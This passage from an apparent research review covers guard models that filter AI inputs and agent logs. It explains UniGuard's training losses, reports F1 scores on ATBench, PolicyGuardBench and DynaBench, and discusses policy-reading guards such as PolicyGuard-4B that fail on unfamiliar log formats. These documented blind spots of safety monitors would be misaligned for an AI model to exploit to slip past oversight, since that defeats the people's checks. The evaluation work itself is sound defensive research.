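where z is an embedding scaled to length 1, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over p and the other inputs in the batch used for comparison. The loss is small when i is closer to p than to inputs from other cases. A third loss penalises high confidence on one version of a case if the model gives the correct label a low probability on the others.

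The test benchmarks were ATBench, which contains agent logs in a new format, and PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, in which the filter has to apply a written policy that comes with the input. These are the F1 scores in per cent:

| System | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, before | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| With classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
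| UniGuard-0.6B, all three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 55.5 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

UniGuard improved on the original guard model by 45.1 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the varied formats gave 32 of those points. On eight tests of the original task, which was to label prompts and answers, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average. Six of those tests used datasets that had also supplied training cases, but F1 also changed by less than a point on the other two. This small drop fits the two-layer theory, which predicts that more varied training inputs reduce the damage from fine-tuning.

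The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the backbone. The original model writes its verdict as text, while UniGuard has a new pooling step and a linear head, and Pham and colleagues report no test of the new head on a frozen backbone. Training did change the embeddings a great deal. The closest match to an input was another version of the same case 3% of the time before training and 43% afterwards. But the original model's F1 score of 4.3 means it missed nearly all violations, and a lower threshold might have caught some of them.

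Pham and colleagues limit their claim to new input formats and don't claim that UniGuard can recognise new kinds of harm. The agent logs in ATBench were also only partly new to UniGuard, because its training data included synthetic agent logs in another format.

### Guard models that read a policy

Some specialised guard models, such as PolicyGuard-4B (2025) and DynaGuard (2026), read a written policy, so they can apply the customer's definition of harm instead of their developer's. Each scored highest among guard models on its own developers' benchmark, but not on the other model's. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6% on PolicyGuardBench but 7.1% on ATBench's agent logs, so learning to apply a policy did not prepare it for a new input format.

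GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, scored well on both policy benchmarks. But a written definition of harm doesn't always help a general-purpose model. When Waibl and colleagues used a longer instruction that included a list of harm categories, three of four general-purpose models were less accurate than with a short question, even though the test prompts followed that list.
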